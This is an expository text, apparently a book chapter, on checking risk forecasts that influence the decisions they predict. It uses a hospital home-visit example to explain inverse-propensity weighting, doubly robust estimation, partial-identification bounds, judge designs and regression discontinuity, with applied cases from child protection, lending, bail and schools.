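Withholding forecasts is unnecessary if they have no effect on outcomes. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a way to test for such an effect before deploying a model. They assign each case a prediction of yes or no at random, wait for the outcomes and compare the two groups with a standard statistical test. The predictions have to be random because a real forecaster predicts yes mainly for people at high risk, whose outcomes would differ from other people's even if nobody read the predictions.

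A hospital can make the same comparison between withheld patients and everyone else, without giving its nurses made-up forecasts. For two groups of equal size with event rates a and b, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

N is about 51 for high-risk patients, with rates of 40% and 22%, and about 57,000 for low-risk patients, with rates of 5% and 4.75%. Gower-Winter and Krempl call settings where the available sample is too small *regions of indistinguishability*. Their formula understates the number of cases needed, because it makes the average test result exactly equal to the threshold for significance. A test of that size detects the effect only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many cases.

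They found no existing dataset designed for this purpose, so they tried the test on records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not detectably in the women's. The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000.

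A positive result is more informative than a negative one because the test compares averages, so if forecasts help some people and harm others, the effects can cancel out. In Dane County, 28% of people committed a new crime when the judge had the score and 27% when the judge did not, a difference well within chance. Griffin and colleagues offer a possible reason, estimating that only about 5% of arrested people would commit an offence or miss court if released on a signature but not if they had to post bail. If that is right, average rates with and without bail differ by at most about five points, and in Dane County even a check against the wrong baseline world would be only slightly inaccurate.

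## Reweighting the decisions that were made

A hospital that has never withheld a forecast still has records of patients whom no nurse visited. In the running example, the readmission rate among these 7,400 mostly low-risk patients is 5.9%, compared with 8.2% in the full records and a true baseline rate of 12%. If the hospital knows how likely each kind of patient was to go unvisited, it can reweight these records to correct for the excess of low-risk patients, without denying anyone a visit.

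A high-risk patient had a 10% chance of getting no visit, so each unvisited high-risk patient represents ten: herself and nine whom the nurses did visit. A low-risk patient had a 90% chance, so each unvisited one represents 1/0.9, or 1.11. Counting the 80 high-risk and 360 low-risk unvisited patients who returned to hospital in this way gives

(80 × 10 + 360 × 1.11) / 10,000 = (800 + 400) / 10,000 = 12%.

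This is *inverse-propensity weighting*. It estimates outcomes in a baseline world where nurses visit nobody, even if they have read every forecast. It works for any score that is an average over patients. Write A = 1 for a patient who gets a visit and A = 0 for one who doesn't, X for the features that the hospital recorded before the decision, and f(X) for the forecast. L(Y, f(X)) is the loss, which for the Brier score is (Y − f(X))². The weighted score is the average over all patients, visited or not, of

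1{A = 0} × L(Y, f(X)) / P(A = 0 | X),

where 1{A = 0} equals 1 for an unvisited patient and 0 for a visited one. In the example, the weighted Brier score is 0.086, the true value. The unvisited patients without weights gave 0.053.

### Why the weights recover the baseline score

The proof needs three assumptions:

- Consistency: an unvisited patient's recorded outcome is her Y(0).
- Overlap: every kind of patient has some chance of getting no visit, so p(X) = P(A = 0 | X) is never zero.
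- No hidden reasons: among patients with the same recorded features, getting a visit is unrelated to Y(0).

Consistency means that Y equals Y(0) whenever A = 0, so the expected value of the weighted score is

E[ 1{A = 0} × L(Y(0), f(X)) / p(X) ].

Now average within each group of patients who share the same X. Without hidden reasons, A and Y(0) are independent inside such a group, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

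E[ p(X) × E[L(Y(0), f(X)) | X] / p(X) ] = E[ L(Y(0), f(X)) ].

The p(X) cancels, which overlap permits because p(X) is not zero. What remains is the forecast's expected loss in the baseline world.

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, prove this for loss functions in general and stress that it holds however bad the forecast is. They also allow the weights to use more features than the forecast does. Their heart-disease forecasts use eight predictors, such as age, smoking and cholesterol, while the weights use dozens more, including health insurance, depression and family history. A hospital can likewise base its weights on anything it recorded before the nurses decided, even if the forecasting system doesn't use it.

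Consistency fails if the hospital phones some of the patients whom nurses don't visit, because "no visit" then covers two kinds of care and the weighted score reflects a mixture of them. It also fails if one patient's visit changes another patient's outcome, as it might for a married couple discharged in the same week.

### Leaving every patient alone as a policy

Computer scientists know the same calculation as *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how a decision rule would have performed from data gathered under a different rule. Each case gets the weight

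(probability of the action taken, under the rule being evaluated) / (probability of that action, under the rule that produced the data).

For the rule "leave every case alone", the numerator is 1 for an unvisited patient and 0 for a visited one, so their weights are 1/p(X) and 0, as before. Checking forecasts of Y(0) is therefore an off-policy evaluation of doing nothing, with the forecast's loss in place of the usual reward.

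The weights can also be set for a baseline world with a different visiting rule. Suppose the hospital knows from before launch that nurses who see no forecast visit 30% of high-risk patients, and that their choices are unrelated to risk within that group. Each unvisited high-risk patient then gets a weight of 0.7/0.1 = 7, and each visited one gets 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. The 80 unvisited patients who returned count as 560 and the 360 visited ones as 120, for a total of 680 out of 2,000, or 34%. This is the hidden-forecast risk that a withholding trial would measure, calculated without hiding any forecasts.

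Search engines use the method on a much larger scale. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) applies it to the minimum score that an advertisement needs for a prominent place on Bing's results page. For five weeks, Bing multiplied this minimum by a new random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on each page view. Reweighting 22 million pages gave estimates of the clicks and revenue that a permanently higher or lower minimum would have brought.

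Bing randomized its own decisions, so the probability of each one was known. The probabilities are also known when a hospital withholds forecasts at random. If it withholds 5% of them, every patient whose forecast is withheld has a weight of 20, and equal weights cancel out of an average. When nurses choose whom to visit, the hospital has to estimate p(X) from its records, usually with a regression model that predicts which patients go unvisited. Most of the practical difficulties come from this step.

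### What large weights cost

The weighted average rests on 7,400 patients, but 200 of them count ten times each, and their luck matters far more than anyone else's. The usual summary is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

10,000² / (200 × 10² + 7,200 × 1.11²) ≈ 3,460.

Weighting has therefore cut the effective sample size by more than half. Even this understates the loss here, because the calculation assumes that outcomes vary equally among patients with large and small weights. A random sample of 3,460 patients, none of them visited, would estimate the 12% to within 1.1 percentage points. The weighted estimate has a 95% interval of 1.8 points either side, because the patients with large weights also have the outcomes that are hardest to predict.

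For the high-risk forecast alone, the sample is the 200 unvisited high-risk patients, and the interval around 40% is 6.8 points either side. This is narrower than the 9.6 points from 100 withheld patients, and no visits had to be withheld to get it. But the advantage disappears as nurses visit more of the high-risk patients. If they reached 99% of them, the 20 unvisited patients would each count 100 times, and the effective sample size would drop to about 480.

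### When nurses know something the records don't

Suppose that the 200 high-risk patients whom nurses skip are healthier than they look on paper. The nurses have met them and can tell. Their risk without a visit is 25%, while the average for all 2,000 is still 40%. Now 50 of the 200 return to hospital instead of 80, and the weighted rate is

(50 × 10 + 400) / 10,000 = 9%.

The correct answer is still 12%. Weighting has helped a little, since the unweighted rate among unvisited patients would be 5.5%.

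The error cannot be detected from the records. The estimated probabilities of 10% and 90% are exactly right for the two recorded groups, and the effective sample size is still 3,460. But the 95% interval, from about 7.7% to 10.3%, excludes the correct answer.

### Normalising, clipping and a second model

Analysts have several ways to make weighted scores steadier, and each gives something up.

*Self-normalised weights* divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. Suppose the nurses skip 220 high-risk patients when 200 was the expected number. The plain estimate rises to 12.8%, because the 220 now stand for 2,200 high-risk patients in a hospital that has 2,000. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 10,200, lowers it to 12.5%. In the original example, normalising narrows the 95% interval from ±1.8 to ±1.6 percentage points. It also prevents a weighted rate from exceeding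 100%, which can happen with the plain estimate in a small sample. The normalised estimate is slightly biased because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, but the bias shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

To *clip* the largest weights, Bottou and colleagues set every weight above a chosen limit to zero and then calculate how much this could have distorted the estimate. With a limit of 8, the hospital would drop all 200 unvisited high-risk patients, and the estimate would be 400/10,000 = 4%. The remaining weights average 0.8 per patient instead of 1, so the fifth of patients no longer represented could add between 0 and 20 percentage points. The true rate then lies between 4% and 24%, give or take sampling error. Clipping is useful when a handful of extreme weights make the estimate unstable, but it works poorly here because it removes the patients whom the forecast is mainly about. In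 the Bing data, a limit equal to the fifth-largest weight gave consistent results.

The *doubly robust estimator* adds a second model, h(X), which predicts the loss of an unvisited patient with features X. The score is the average over all patients of

h(X) + 1{A = 0} / p(X) × [L(Y, f(X)) − h(X)].

The first term predicts everyone's loss, and the second uses the unvisited patients to correct that prediction. To estimate the readmission rate, we replace the loss with the outcome Y, so h(X) becomes a predicted baseline risk. Suppose h wrongly gives high-risk patients a risk of 25%, and its average prediction across all the hospital's patients is 9%. It predicts 50 readmissions among the 200 unvisited high-risk patients, but the records show 80. Each of the 30 extra readmissions has a weight of 10, so together they add 300/10,000, or 3 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 12%.

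The correction also works when the weights are wrong but h is right. Suppose the hospital believes that nurses skip 20% of high-risk patients when they really skip 10%. It then gives each skipped patient a weight of 5 instead of 10, and weighting alone yields 8%. If h is right, the surplus among unvisited patients averages zero, and multiplying it by the wrong weight still gives zero.

| Estimated rate without visits (truth: 12%) | Weighting | h alone | Doubly robust |
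|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| h wrong | 12% | 9% | 12% |
| Weights wrong | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 9% | 10.5% |
| Nurses skip healthier patients | 9% | 9% | 9% |

When both models are wrong, the estimate's error is the product of their separate errors. For high-risk patients, h is 15 points too low and the weights are half what they should be, so the estimate for that group is 7.5 points too low. The group makes up a fifth of the hospital's patients, so the overall estimate is 1.5 points too low. The product of two small errors is much smaller than either one, so analysts can use flexible machine-learning models whose errors shrink slowly as the data grow. If each model is off by about a tenth, the product is about a hundredth, roughly the size of ordinary sampling error with 10,000 patients.

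The last row of the table shows the important limitation. Both models are trained on the patients whom nurses skipped. When those patients are unusual in ways that nobody recorded, both models are wrong in the same way, and the surplus that would correct them does not appear.

The method also takes more work than weighting, since somebody has to build and defend two models, but it narrows the interval in the example to 1.4 points either side. Boyer and colleagues recommend weighting when the outcome is very rare or when more is known about how people chose the action, and modelling the loss when the process behind the outcomes is well understood.

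*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) applies the doubly robust calculation to individual patients to find groups whose risk a clinical model underpredicts or overpredicts. With correct models, an unvisited high-risk patient who returns to hospital gets a value of 0.4 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.4, one who doesn't gets −3.6, and a visited one gets 0.4. None of these values makes sense as one person's outcome, but they average 0.4 over many high-risk patients.

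### Why AUROC needs weights on pairs

AUROC is an average over pairs of patients, so the weights have to apply to pairs. A pair of patients i and j enters the comparison only if nurses visited neither of them, which has probability p(Xᵢ) × p(Xⱼ). The correct weight for the pair is therefore 1 / (p(Xᵢ) × p(Xⱼ)).

In the example, a pair of high-risk patients has a weight of 100, a mixed pair 11.1, and a pair of low-risk patients 1.23. With these weights, AUROC rises from 0.582 to 0.765, the true value. An analyst who weighted only the patients who returned and left the others unweighted would get 0.825 and think the forecast is better than it is.

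AUROC compares pairs of patients, and each pair's weight is the product of the two patients' weights, so a few heavily weighted patients distort it more than they distort other scores. AUROC can also easily mislead when analysts mix treated and untreated patients. Chen and colleagues show that the AUROC for everyone in a trial is a weighted average of four AUROCs, one for each way the treatment can be split between the two members of a pair. If half the patients get the treatment, the AUROC that describes the baseline world makes up only a quarter of that average.

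### Simulations in which the truth is known

In simulated data, researchers can compare a weighted estimate of a model's error with the true error. Boyer and colleagues drew 1,000 cases at a time, treated about half of them, and fitted two models, one that ignored treatment and one designed to predict outcomes without it. They averaged the results of 10,000 repetitions. On recorded outcomes, the model that ignored treatment had the lower mean squared error, 2.9 compared with 5.5. With no treatment, its true error was 3.6 and the other model's was 1.0, so ranking the models by recorded outcomes put the worse one first. The weighted estimates were also 3.6 and 1.0.

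The weights in that experiment came from a model of the right form. In another experiment, with yes-or-no outcomes, the true AUROC was 0.784, but the recorded outcomes gave 0.742. Weighting gave 0.782 when the propensity model was right and 0.762 when it left out a nonlinear term. The doubly robust estimate stayed within 0.002 of the truth when either of its two models was wrong. Weighting is simpler than modelling the loss, but its Brier scores varied about 55% more from one simulation to the next.

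Reweighting is harder when treatment begins long after the forecast, as it often does. A patient with a ten-year risk of heart disease might start taking statins in year six. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) handles this by following each patient until she departs from the strategy being studied, such as "never start treatment". The method discards the rest of her record and weights the patients who remain by the inverse of their chance of having remained. If a patient has an 80% chance of staying untreated at each of five visits and does so, her weight at the end is 1/0.8⁵, or about 3.

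Checking a model only on the people who never started treatment overstates how often events happen. Somebody who has a heart attack in year two can no longer start statins as a preventive in year six, so early events keep people in the untreated group. In simulations of 3,000 patients, repeated 1,000 times, this group had 14.5% more events than a sound model had predicted. With weights, the difference was 0.2%, the same as in data where nobody got treatment. Keogh and van Geloven tested a model that predicted too many events, for which the true ratio of observed to predicted events was 0.86. The weighted estimate was also 0.86, while using only untreated people gave 0.97, close enough to 1 that the model would have passed.

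They then broke the assumptions one at a time:

- With almost no overlap, on average only 31 of the 3,000 patients were still untreated after the last visit. The ratio of observed to predicted events was hardly affected, but AUROC came out 0.054 too high.
- With weights that ignored the feature driving treatment, the ratio was 0.03 too low in one set of simulations and 0.15 too low in another, where treatment and the ignored feature both had stronger effects.
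- With a badly specified propensity model, the damage ranged from almost nothing to about the same size.

Across all the broken scenarios, weighting had less bias than the shortcut in 58 of 64 comparisons in the first set and 52 of 64 in the second. This is a reason to prefer weighting, but the shortcut is a low standard, and an error of 0.15 in the ratio is large enough to make a good forecast look bad.

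### Child protection, heart disease and liver transplants

With real records, nobody knows the correct answer, so researchers need indirect evidence. The most thorough attempt to find it is by Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. They used more than 30,000 calls to a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate each family. The baseline world is one without an investigation, and the outcome is another call about the child within six months. They trained two models, one on all the calls and the other only on calls that staff did not investigate.

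Which model looked better depended on the method of evaluation. The model trained on all calls looked better when both were judged by recorded outcomes for all calls. The two models looked equally good on calls that were not investigated. The model trained on uninvestigated calls had better ranking and calibration in the doubly robust evaluation, while the other model underestimated risk. Recorded outcomes also made the model trained on uninvestigated calls look unfair to black families, because staff investigated them more often and investigations reduced the risk. It was well calibrated for both black and white families in the doubly robust evaluation.

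To check which verdict was right, Coston and colleagues compared the models' scores with what social workers did later. If social workers judge risk competently, the children they placed in foster care should have had the highest scores, and the children whose cases they never opened should have had the lowest. The model trained on uninvestigated calls gave this order, but the other model rated the unopened cases as the riskiest. When each model flagged half of all calls, roughly the share that staff investigated, the model trained on uninvestigated calls flagged 73% of the children who later went into foster care, and the other flagged little more than half. Neither model was trained to predict placement. The model trained on uninvestigated calls had an AUROC of 0.62 on that task, and the other had 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

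This supports the doubly robust evaluation's finding about which model is better, but gives less evidence about whether either model's probabilities are right. If hotline staff acted on reasons missing from the records, the uninvestigated families were safer than their records suggest. A model trained on those families and an evaluation that relies on them would then share the same error, so the evaluation would not reveal it. Coston and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the records have over 1,000 features, including the staff's ratings of risk and danger. Recording such ratings is an easy precaution that turns part of a private judgement into data.

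Boyer and colleagues studied the ten-year risk of heart disease without statins, using 4,149 participants in an American study. On recorded outcomes, an ordinary model scored slightly better than a statin-free one, with Brier scores of 0.069 and 0.072. All three adjusted methods reversed the order, with doubly robust estimates of 0.090 and 0.087. The gap is smaller than the standard error of either score, so the reversal alone would not settle which model to use. The more useful finding is that the three methods gave the ordinary model different scores: 0.086 from modelling the loss, 0.090 from the doubly robust estimator and 0.109 from weighting. These scores should agree if the models behind them are right, and Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one of those models is probably wrong. They describe AUROC as lower without statins, but the figures they report are higher, rising from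 0.710 to 0.740 for the ordinary model in the doubly robust estimate.

Keogh and van Geloven used the records of 43,190 people on the American waiting list for liver transplants. Their model predicted that 54% would die or become too ill for a transplant within three years if they never got one, and the weighted records agreed closely. The weighted AUROC was 0.78, almost the same as among people who never had a transplant. The scaled Brier score, which measures the improvement over giving everyone the average risk, was 67% with weights and 18% without. But for a forecast whose calibration curve rises steadily, the scaled Brier score cannot exceed 2 × AUROC − 1, which here is 56%. At least one of the weighted scores is therefore probably wrong, even though the average predicted risk closely matched the weighted records.

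### What to ask for before believing a weighted score

*ipeval*, by van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven, describes an R package that makes these calculations easy. It computes weighted AUROC, Brier scores and calibration for a treatment that either happens or doesn't at a single point in time. Its demonstration compares two models on 10,000 simulated patients. One model ignores that doctors treat sicker people, so it predicts that treatment raises the risk. Its Brier score is better than the other model's on recorded outcomes (0.197 compared with 0.208), but worse when outcomes are weighted to represent no one being treated (0.208 compared with 0.194). Checking only how the models rank patients would miss this difference, because the two weighted AUROCs are identical. Once treatment is the same for everyone, both models rank patients by the same single feature.

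By default, the package prints the assumptions next to the scores and advises users to look for outliers among the weights. An auditor should ask for the weights separately at each level of the forecast, because an overall effective sample size of 3,460 is a poor guide to a high-risk group of 200 patients. If some kinds of patient have weights in the hundreds, or nurses visited all of them, the score provides almost no information about those patients, and the hospital needs the methods for fixed rules and missing overlap. Some analysts drop such patients, but the score then applies to a different population, and they have to say so when they report it.

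After weighting, the unvisited patients should also resemble the hospital's patients as a whole. In the example, 20% of both groups are high-risk. With the mistaken weight of 5, the share in the weighted group would be 11%, so analysts can catch the mistake before looking at any outcomes. The same comparison works for age, diagnosis and any other recorded feature.

Boyer and colleagues computed the score by weighting, by modelling the loss and by the doubly robust formula, which is worth doing because disagreement between the results shows that a model is wrong. Agreement is less informative, since all three methods give 9% when nurses skip healthier patients.

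Bottou and colleagues report the uncertainty from sample size separately from the uncertainty about cases that clipping removed, which shows whether more data would narrow an interval that is too wide. In the clipped example, sampling error is 0.4 points either side, while the missing high-risk patients leave a range of 20 points. Another year of the same records would reduce only the sampling error. To learn about those patients, the hospital would have to leave more of them unvisited.

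A small random sample can detect hidden reasons that none of these checks can. Suppose the hospital also withholds a random 5% of its forecasts, and nurses visit only because of a forecast. If they skip healthier patients, the high-risk group's estimated baseline risk is 25% from the weighted records, but about 40% from the 100 or so patients whose forecasts were withheld. With samples of this size, the difference would be statistically significant about three times in four.

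## When decisions followed a fixed rule or unrecorded reasons

Suppose the hospital replaces its nurses' judgement with a rule that every patient rated 30% or higher gets a visit and nobody else does. All 2,000 high-risk patients now get a visit, so their chance of going unvisited is zero and the weight 1/p(X) is undefined. The hospital can still check the 5% forecast directly from its records, because no low-risk patient gets a visit, but it has no outcomes for unvisited high-risk patients to compare with the 40% forecast.

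When nurses do use their judgement, the weights can be calculated but may be wrong. In the earlier example, nurses skipped 200 high-risk patients who were healthier than their records suggested, so weighting estimated the group's baseline risk at 25% instead of the true 40%.

No method can recover the missing outcomes from the records alone. Each remedy adds an assumption, so it helps to know first how much can be concluded from the records without one.

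### The widest possible range

Let π be the share of a group that nurses visited, m the readmission rate among those they didn't visit, and q the rate that the visited patients would have had without a visit. Then

baseline rate = (1 − π) × m + π × q.

The records give π and m, but q could be anything from 0 to 1. The baseline rate therefore lies between (1 − π) × m and (1 − π) × m + π, a range as wide as the share of patients visited. Economists use the term *partial identification* when data narrow a quantity to a range but don't determine its value. The economist Charles Manski did much of the founding work from 1989 onwards.

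Under the fixed rule, π is 1 for the high-risk group, so the auditor again has no baseline outcomes for these patients. Their baseline rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, which puts the rate for the whole hospital between 4% and 24%, the same range as after clipping.

The scores have ranges too. AUROC could be anywhere from 0.40, which is worse than guessing, to 0.92. The Brier score lies between 0.070 and 0.110, a narrow range that offers little reassurance. A 40% forecast adds a squared error of 0.16 if the patient stays well and 0.36 if she returns, so the Brier score can't move far even when no high-risk patient's baseline outcome is known.

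The range can be narrower if the hospital only wants to know whether a rule based on the forecast would choose patients better than its nurses do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for such comparisons. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that, with one set of human decisions to compare against, the uncertainty comes only from cases in which the human acted and the AI would not have. If both would visit a patient, any mistake counts equally against both and cancels out. In the original example, nurses visited 2,600 patients, but only 800 of them were low-risk patients whom the rule would skip. The comparison therefore has unknown outcomes for 8% of patients, while a full check of the forecast has them for 26%.

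### Stating how much the nurses could have known

The full range allows for absurd possibilities, such as every visited patient being certain to return. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace it with an explicit limit on hidden reasons. In the hospital's terms, let δ(x) be the difference in baseline risk between visited and unvisited patients who have the same recorded features x. Then

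baseline risk(x) = m(x) + π(x) × δ(x).

If δ is zero, there are no hidden reasons and weighting is correct. If δ can take any possible value, the result is the worst-case range. The analyst makes an assumption between these extremes, for example that without the visit, visited patients would have returned between 1 and Γ times as often as similar unvisited ones.

In the earlier example, the nurses who skip healthier patients visit 90% of the high-risk group, and 25% of the high-risk patients they don't visit return. We assume the nurses have no unrecorded reasons for choosing which low-risk patients to visit, so the 5% return rate among those they don't visit is correct.

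| Limit on visited patients' baseline risk | High-risk group | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Same as unvisited (Γ = 1) | 25% | 9% |
| Up to 1.5 times | 25–36% | 9–11.3% |
| Up to 2 times | 25–47.5% | 9–13.5% |
| Up to 3 times | 25–70% | 9–18% |
| No limit in either direction | 2.5–92.5% | 4.5–22.5% |

The forecast of 40% first fits the records when Γ reaches 1.67. Reporting that figure is often more useful than picking a row, because it turns a statistical dispute into a question for the nurses about whether they could have identified patients whose risk was only three-fifths that of others with the same chart. That doesn't seem far-fetched if a nurse who has met the patient knows whether she lives alone and can manage her pills.

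Rambachan and colleagues tried the method on 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank knew whether an applicant defaulted only if it had made the loan, which happened for about a third of applications. Assuming no hidden reasons, a benchmark credit score had a mean squared error of 0.143. If applicants without loans could be up to twice as likely to default as similar borrowers, the error was between 0.138 and 0.182. The AUROC of 0.637 became a range of 0.575 to 0.705 at a limit of only 1.5. (The benchmark seems poorly calibrated in any case. About 2% of the bank's borrowers defaulted within the five months studied, and forecasting 2% for all of them would give an error of about 0.02.)

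The score also had a larger error for applicants with below-median incomes, 0.169 compared with 0.136. That gap could disappear only if applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. Lending experts can debate whether that is plausible.

Instead of guessing the limit, an analyst can calculate it from a *proxy outcome*. An applicant who was refused a loan may still have a credit card, and the bank can see whether she defaults on it. Suppose 8% of refused applicants default on a card, and that card and loan outcomes agree for 95% of people. If the refused applicants had received loans, between 3% and 13% of them would have defaulted. The 95% can only be measured among borrowers who got loans, so the analyst must assume that it also holds for refused applicants. Proxies are harder to find for home visits, because a visit that prevents a readmission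 probably also changes most other things the hospital could measure afterwards.

None of this helps under the fixed rule. With every high-risk patient visited, there is no m(x) to multiply by Γ.

### Lenient and strict decision makers

D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. If an algorithm would have refused a loan that a loan officer approved, he could look up whether the borrower repaid, but he had no outcome to check if the algorithm would have approved a loan that the officer refused. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation, in which people's past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if a judge releases him.

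Judges differ in how many people they release, and many courts assign cases to them more or less at random. A lenient judge's records therefore include outcomes for people whom a strict judge would have jailed. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these records in a method called *contraction*. For example, suppose two judges each have 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 800, and the strict judge releases 600, of whom 75 miss court. To estimate how an algorithm would do at the strict judge's release rate, contraction starts with the 800 people the lenient judge released and removes the 200 whom the algorithm rates riskiest. If 60 of the remaining 600 missed court, the algorithm's failure rate is 6% of all defendants, compared with 7.5% for the strict judge.

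Contraction compares decisions but doesn't check probabilities, and it works only for release rates no higher than the lenient judge's. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues used judge assignment for a similar evaluation of bail decisions, and varied their assumptions about how often jailed defendants would have missed court. Rambachan and colleagues point out that both studies' estimates of the failure rate are single points within the range the data allow.

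Checking the baseline forecast itself requires going beyond the most lenient decision maker. Suppose three nursing teams receive high-risk patients according to the day of discharge, and every team skips the healthiest patients first:

- The strictest team in this sense visits 90% of its patients, and 22% of those it skips return.
- Another visits 70%, and 26% of those it skips return.
- The most lenient visits 50%, and 30% of those it skips return.

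The rate rises by four points for each additional 20% of patients skipped. Extending this straight line to a team that skips everyone gives 40%, the correct answer. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses this kind of extrapolation. The estimate is imprecise even if the straight line is right. If the teams divide the 2,000 high-risk patients equally, the 95% interval extends about 16 points either side of 40%.

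The line can also be badly wrong. Suppose one team is excellent at spotting healthy patients and skips only 10%, of whom 22% return. Another skips 50% at random, of whom 40% return. A line through these two points reaches 62.5% when extended to a team that skips everyone, so a correct forecast of 40% looks far too low. Extrapolation requires teams to differ only in how many patients they visit, not in how well they choose them. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example of judges who fail this requirement. One judge finds 59% of defendants liable, wrongly including 20 of 400 careful people. Another finds 51% liable but wrongly includes 180 of the 400. The requirement usually takes the form that a stricter decision maker acts on everyone a lenient one would. Rambachan and colleagues consider this particularly unlikely to hold when the comparison is between people.

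Even without the line, comparing the teams narrows the range. The unskilled team observes baseline outcomes only for the half of its patients it doesn't visit. Of all its patients, 20% go unvisited and return, and 30% go unvisited and stay well, so the baseline rate is between 20% and 70%. A third team visits 55% of its patients and chooses them well, so that 9% of all its patients go unvisited and return and 36% go unvisited and stay well. So at least 36% of patients would stay well without a visit, which lowers the upper limit to 64%. D'Amour describes the same method for randomised trials, taking each limit from whichever group of decision makers gives the tighter one.

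These limits depend on two assumptions. The first is that the teams receive similar patients, which the hospital can partly check by comparing the patients' recorded features. The second is that a team affects readmission only through its visits. If the team that visits least also phones patients most, the outcomes of the patients it skips will include any effect of the calls.

If every team visits patients with heart failure, comparing teams can't show what would have happened to those patients without a visit. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with such cases, where all the experts agree. It proposes filling in the missing outcomes from the experts' shared decision where there is reason to think that they agree because they are right. This can help train a model, but checking a forecast against the filled-in outcomes only measures how well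 it agrees with the nurses.

### Just above and just below the cut-off

A fixed rule leaves no lenient teams to compare, but patients just above and just below its cut-off can be compared. Suppose the hospital's forecasts can now take any value between 0 and 100%, and it still visits patients rated 30% or higher. The hospital can check forecasts below 30% directly, since nobody visits those patients. Patients rated 29% and 31% differ very little, but only those rated 31% get a visit. If 29% of the patients just below the cut-off return and 15% of those just above it do, visits appear to roughly halve the risk for patients near the cut-off. This is a *regression discontinuity* design. It assumes that baseline risk changes smoothly with the forecast, which fails if staff raise favoured patients' forecasts to get them a visit or if another service uses the same cut-off.

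The unvisited side matters most for checking accuracy. Its records show whether forecasts just under 30% are accurate and, assuming smoothness, whether forecasts of exactly 30% are too, but they are not a reliable check on a forecast of 60%.

Such a comparison may cover only a small share of cases, as it did for Wisconsin's dropout warning system. The system predicted each pupil's probability of graduating on time. For most pupils, a score below about 0.755 was labelled "high risk", a score above about 0.815 "low risk", and anything in between "moderate". *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared pupils on either side of each line in districts that used the system. Getting the high-risk label instead of the moderate one raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from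 −2 to 12. That estimate used only the 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the line, of the roughly 215,000 in the study. A broader test of whether the scores help to predict graduation after accounting for all the other data was also inconclusive.

Perdomo and colleagues judged the scores against recorded outcomes and concluded that the system sorts pupils accurately. About 97% of low-risk pupils, 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils graduated on time. The conclusion probably holds even after allowing for the effect of the high-risk label. If that label had the same effect on all high-risk pupils as on those near the cutoff, between about 58% and 72% of them would have graduated on time if labelled moderate-risk instead, still well below 83%.

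As probabilities, the scores were much too pessimistic. White pupils with a score of around 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. A label effect of at most 12 points could not explain this 45-point gap, but these pupils were far from the cut-off, and their schools' help may have had a much larger effect. Perdomo and colleagues call the error benign because higher scores still went with higher graduation rates. That is fair within a group of pupils but less so between groups, because non-white pupils who were equally likely to graduate had scores of about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached them later.

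### Assuming the effect of the action

The Wisconsin calculation took an effect measured in one place and applied it elsewhere. A hospital can do the same on purpose. Under the fixed rule, 400 of the 2,000 high-risk patients return after a visit, or 20%. If a trial at another hospital found that visits halve the risk, the baseline rate here is 20% / 0.5 = 40%. *Sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with other plausible effects. If visits prevent 40% of readmissions, the baseline rate is 33%, and if they prevent 60%, it is 50%. The overall rate is then between 10.7% and 14%. This range is much narrower than 4% to 24%, but entirely because of what the hospital assumes about the effect of visits.

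The check becomes circular when the forecast already relies on the auditor's assumption about the effect of visits. Suppose visits have no effect, so the high-risk patients' recorded rate of 20% is also their true baseline risk. The developers think visits halve the risk, so they double the recorded rate and forecast 40%. The auditor makes the same adjustment and finds the forecast perfectly calibrated. This would happen whatever effect they had both assumed.

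In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty with models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using the records of four million people in the UK. The models take the effects of treatment from published research. To test the models, the researchers used the same published effects to adjust the recorded times of heart attacks and strokes to what they would have been under a given treatment strategy. They acknowledge that this tests the predictions only if the effects are right. The test is only partly circular, because it can still expose a model that ranks people badly or gives the wrong risk for people who were never treated.

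They then let the treatment effects used in the test differ from those in the models and found almost no change in calibration or ranking across the whole population. Among people already on treatment, the differences were small and confined to those with the highest predicted risks. The result for the whole population is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people weren't taking the drugs and an error in a drug's effect would therefore have little influence on the average. Only 7% of the men and 8% of the women were taking blood-pressure drugs at the start, and about 3% were taking statins.

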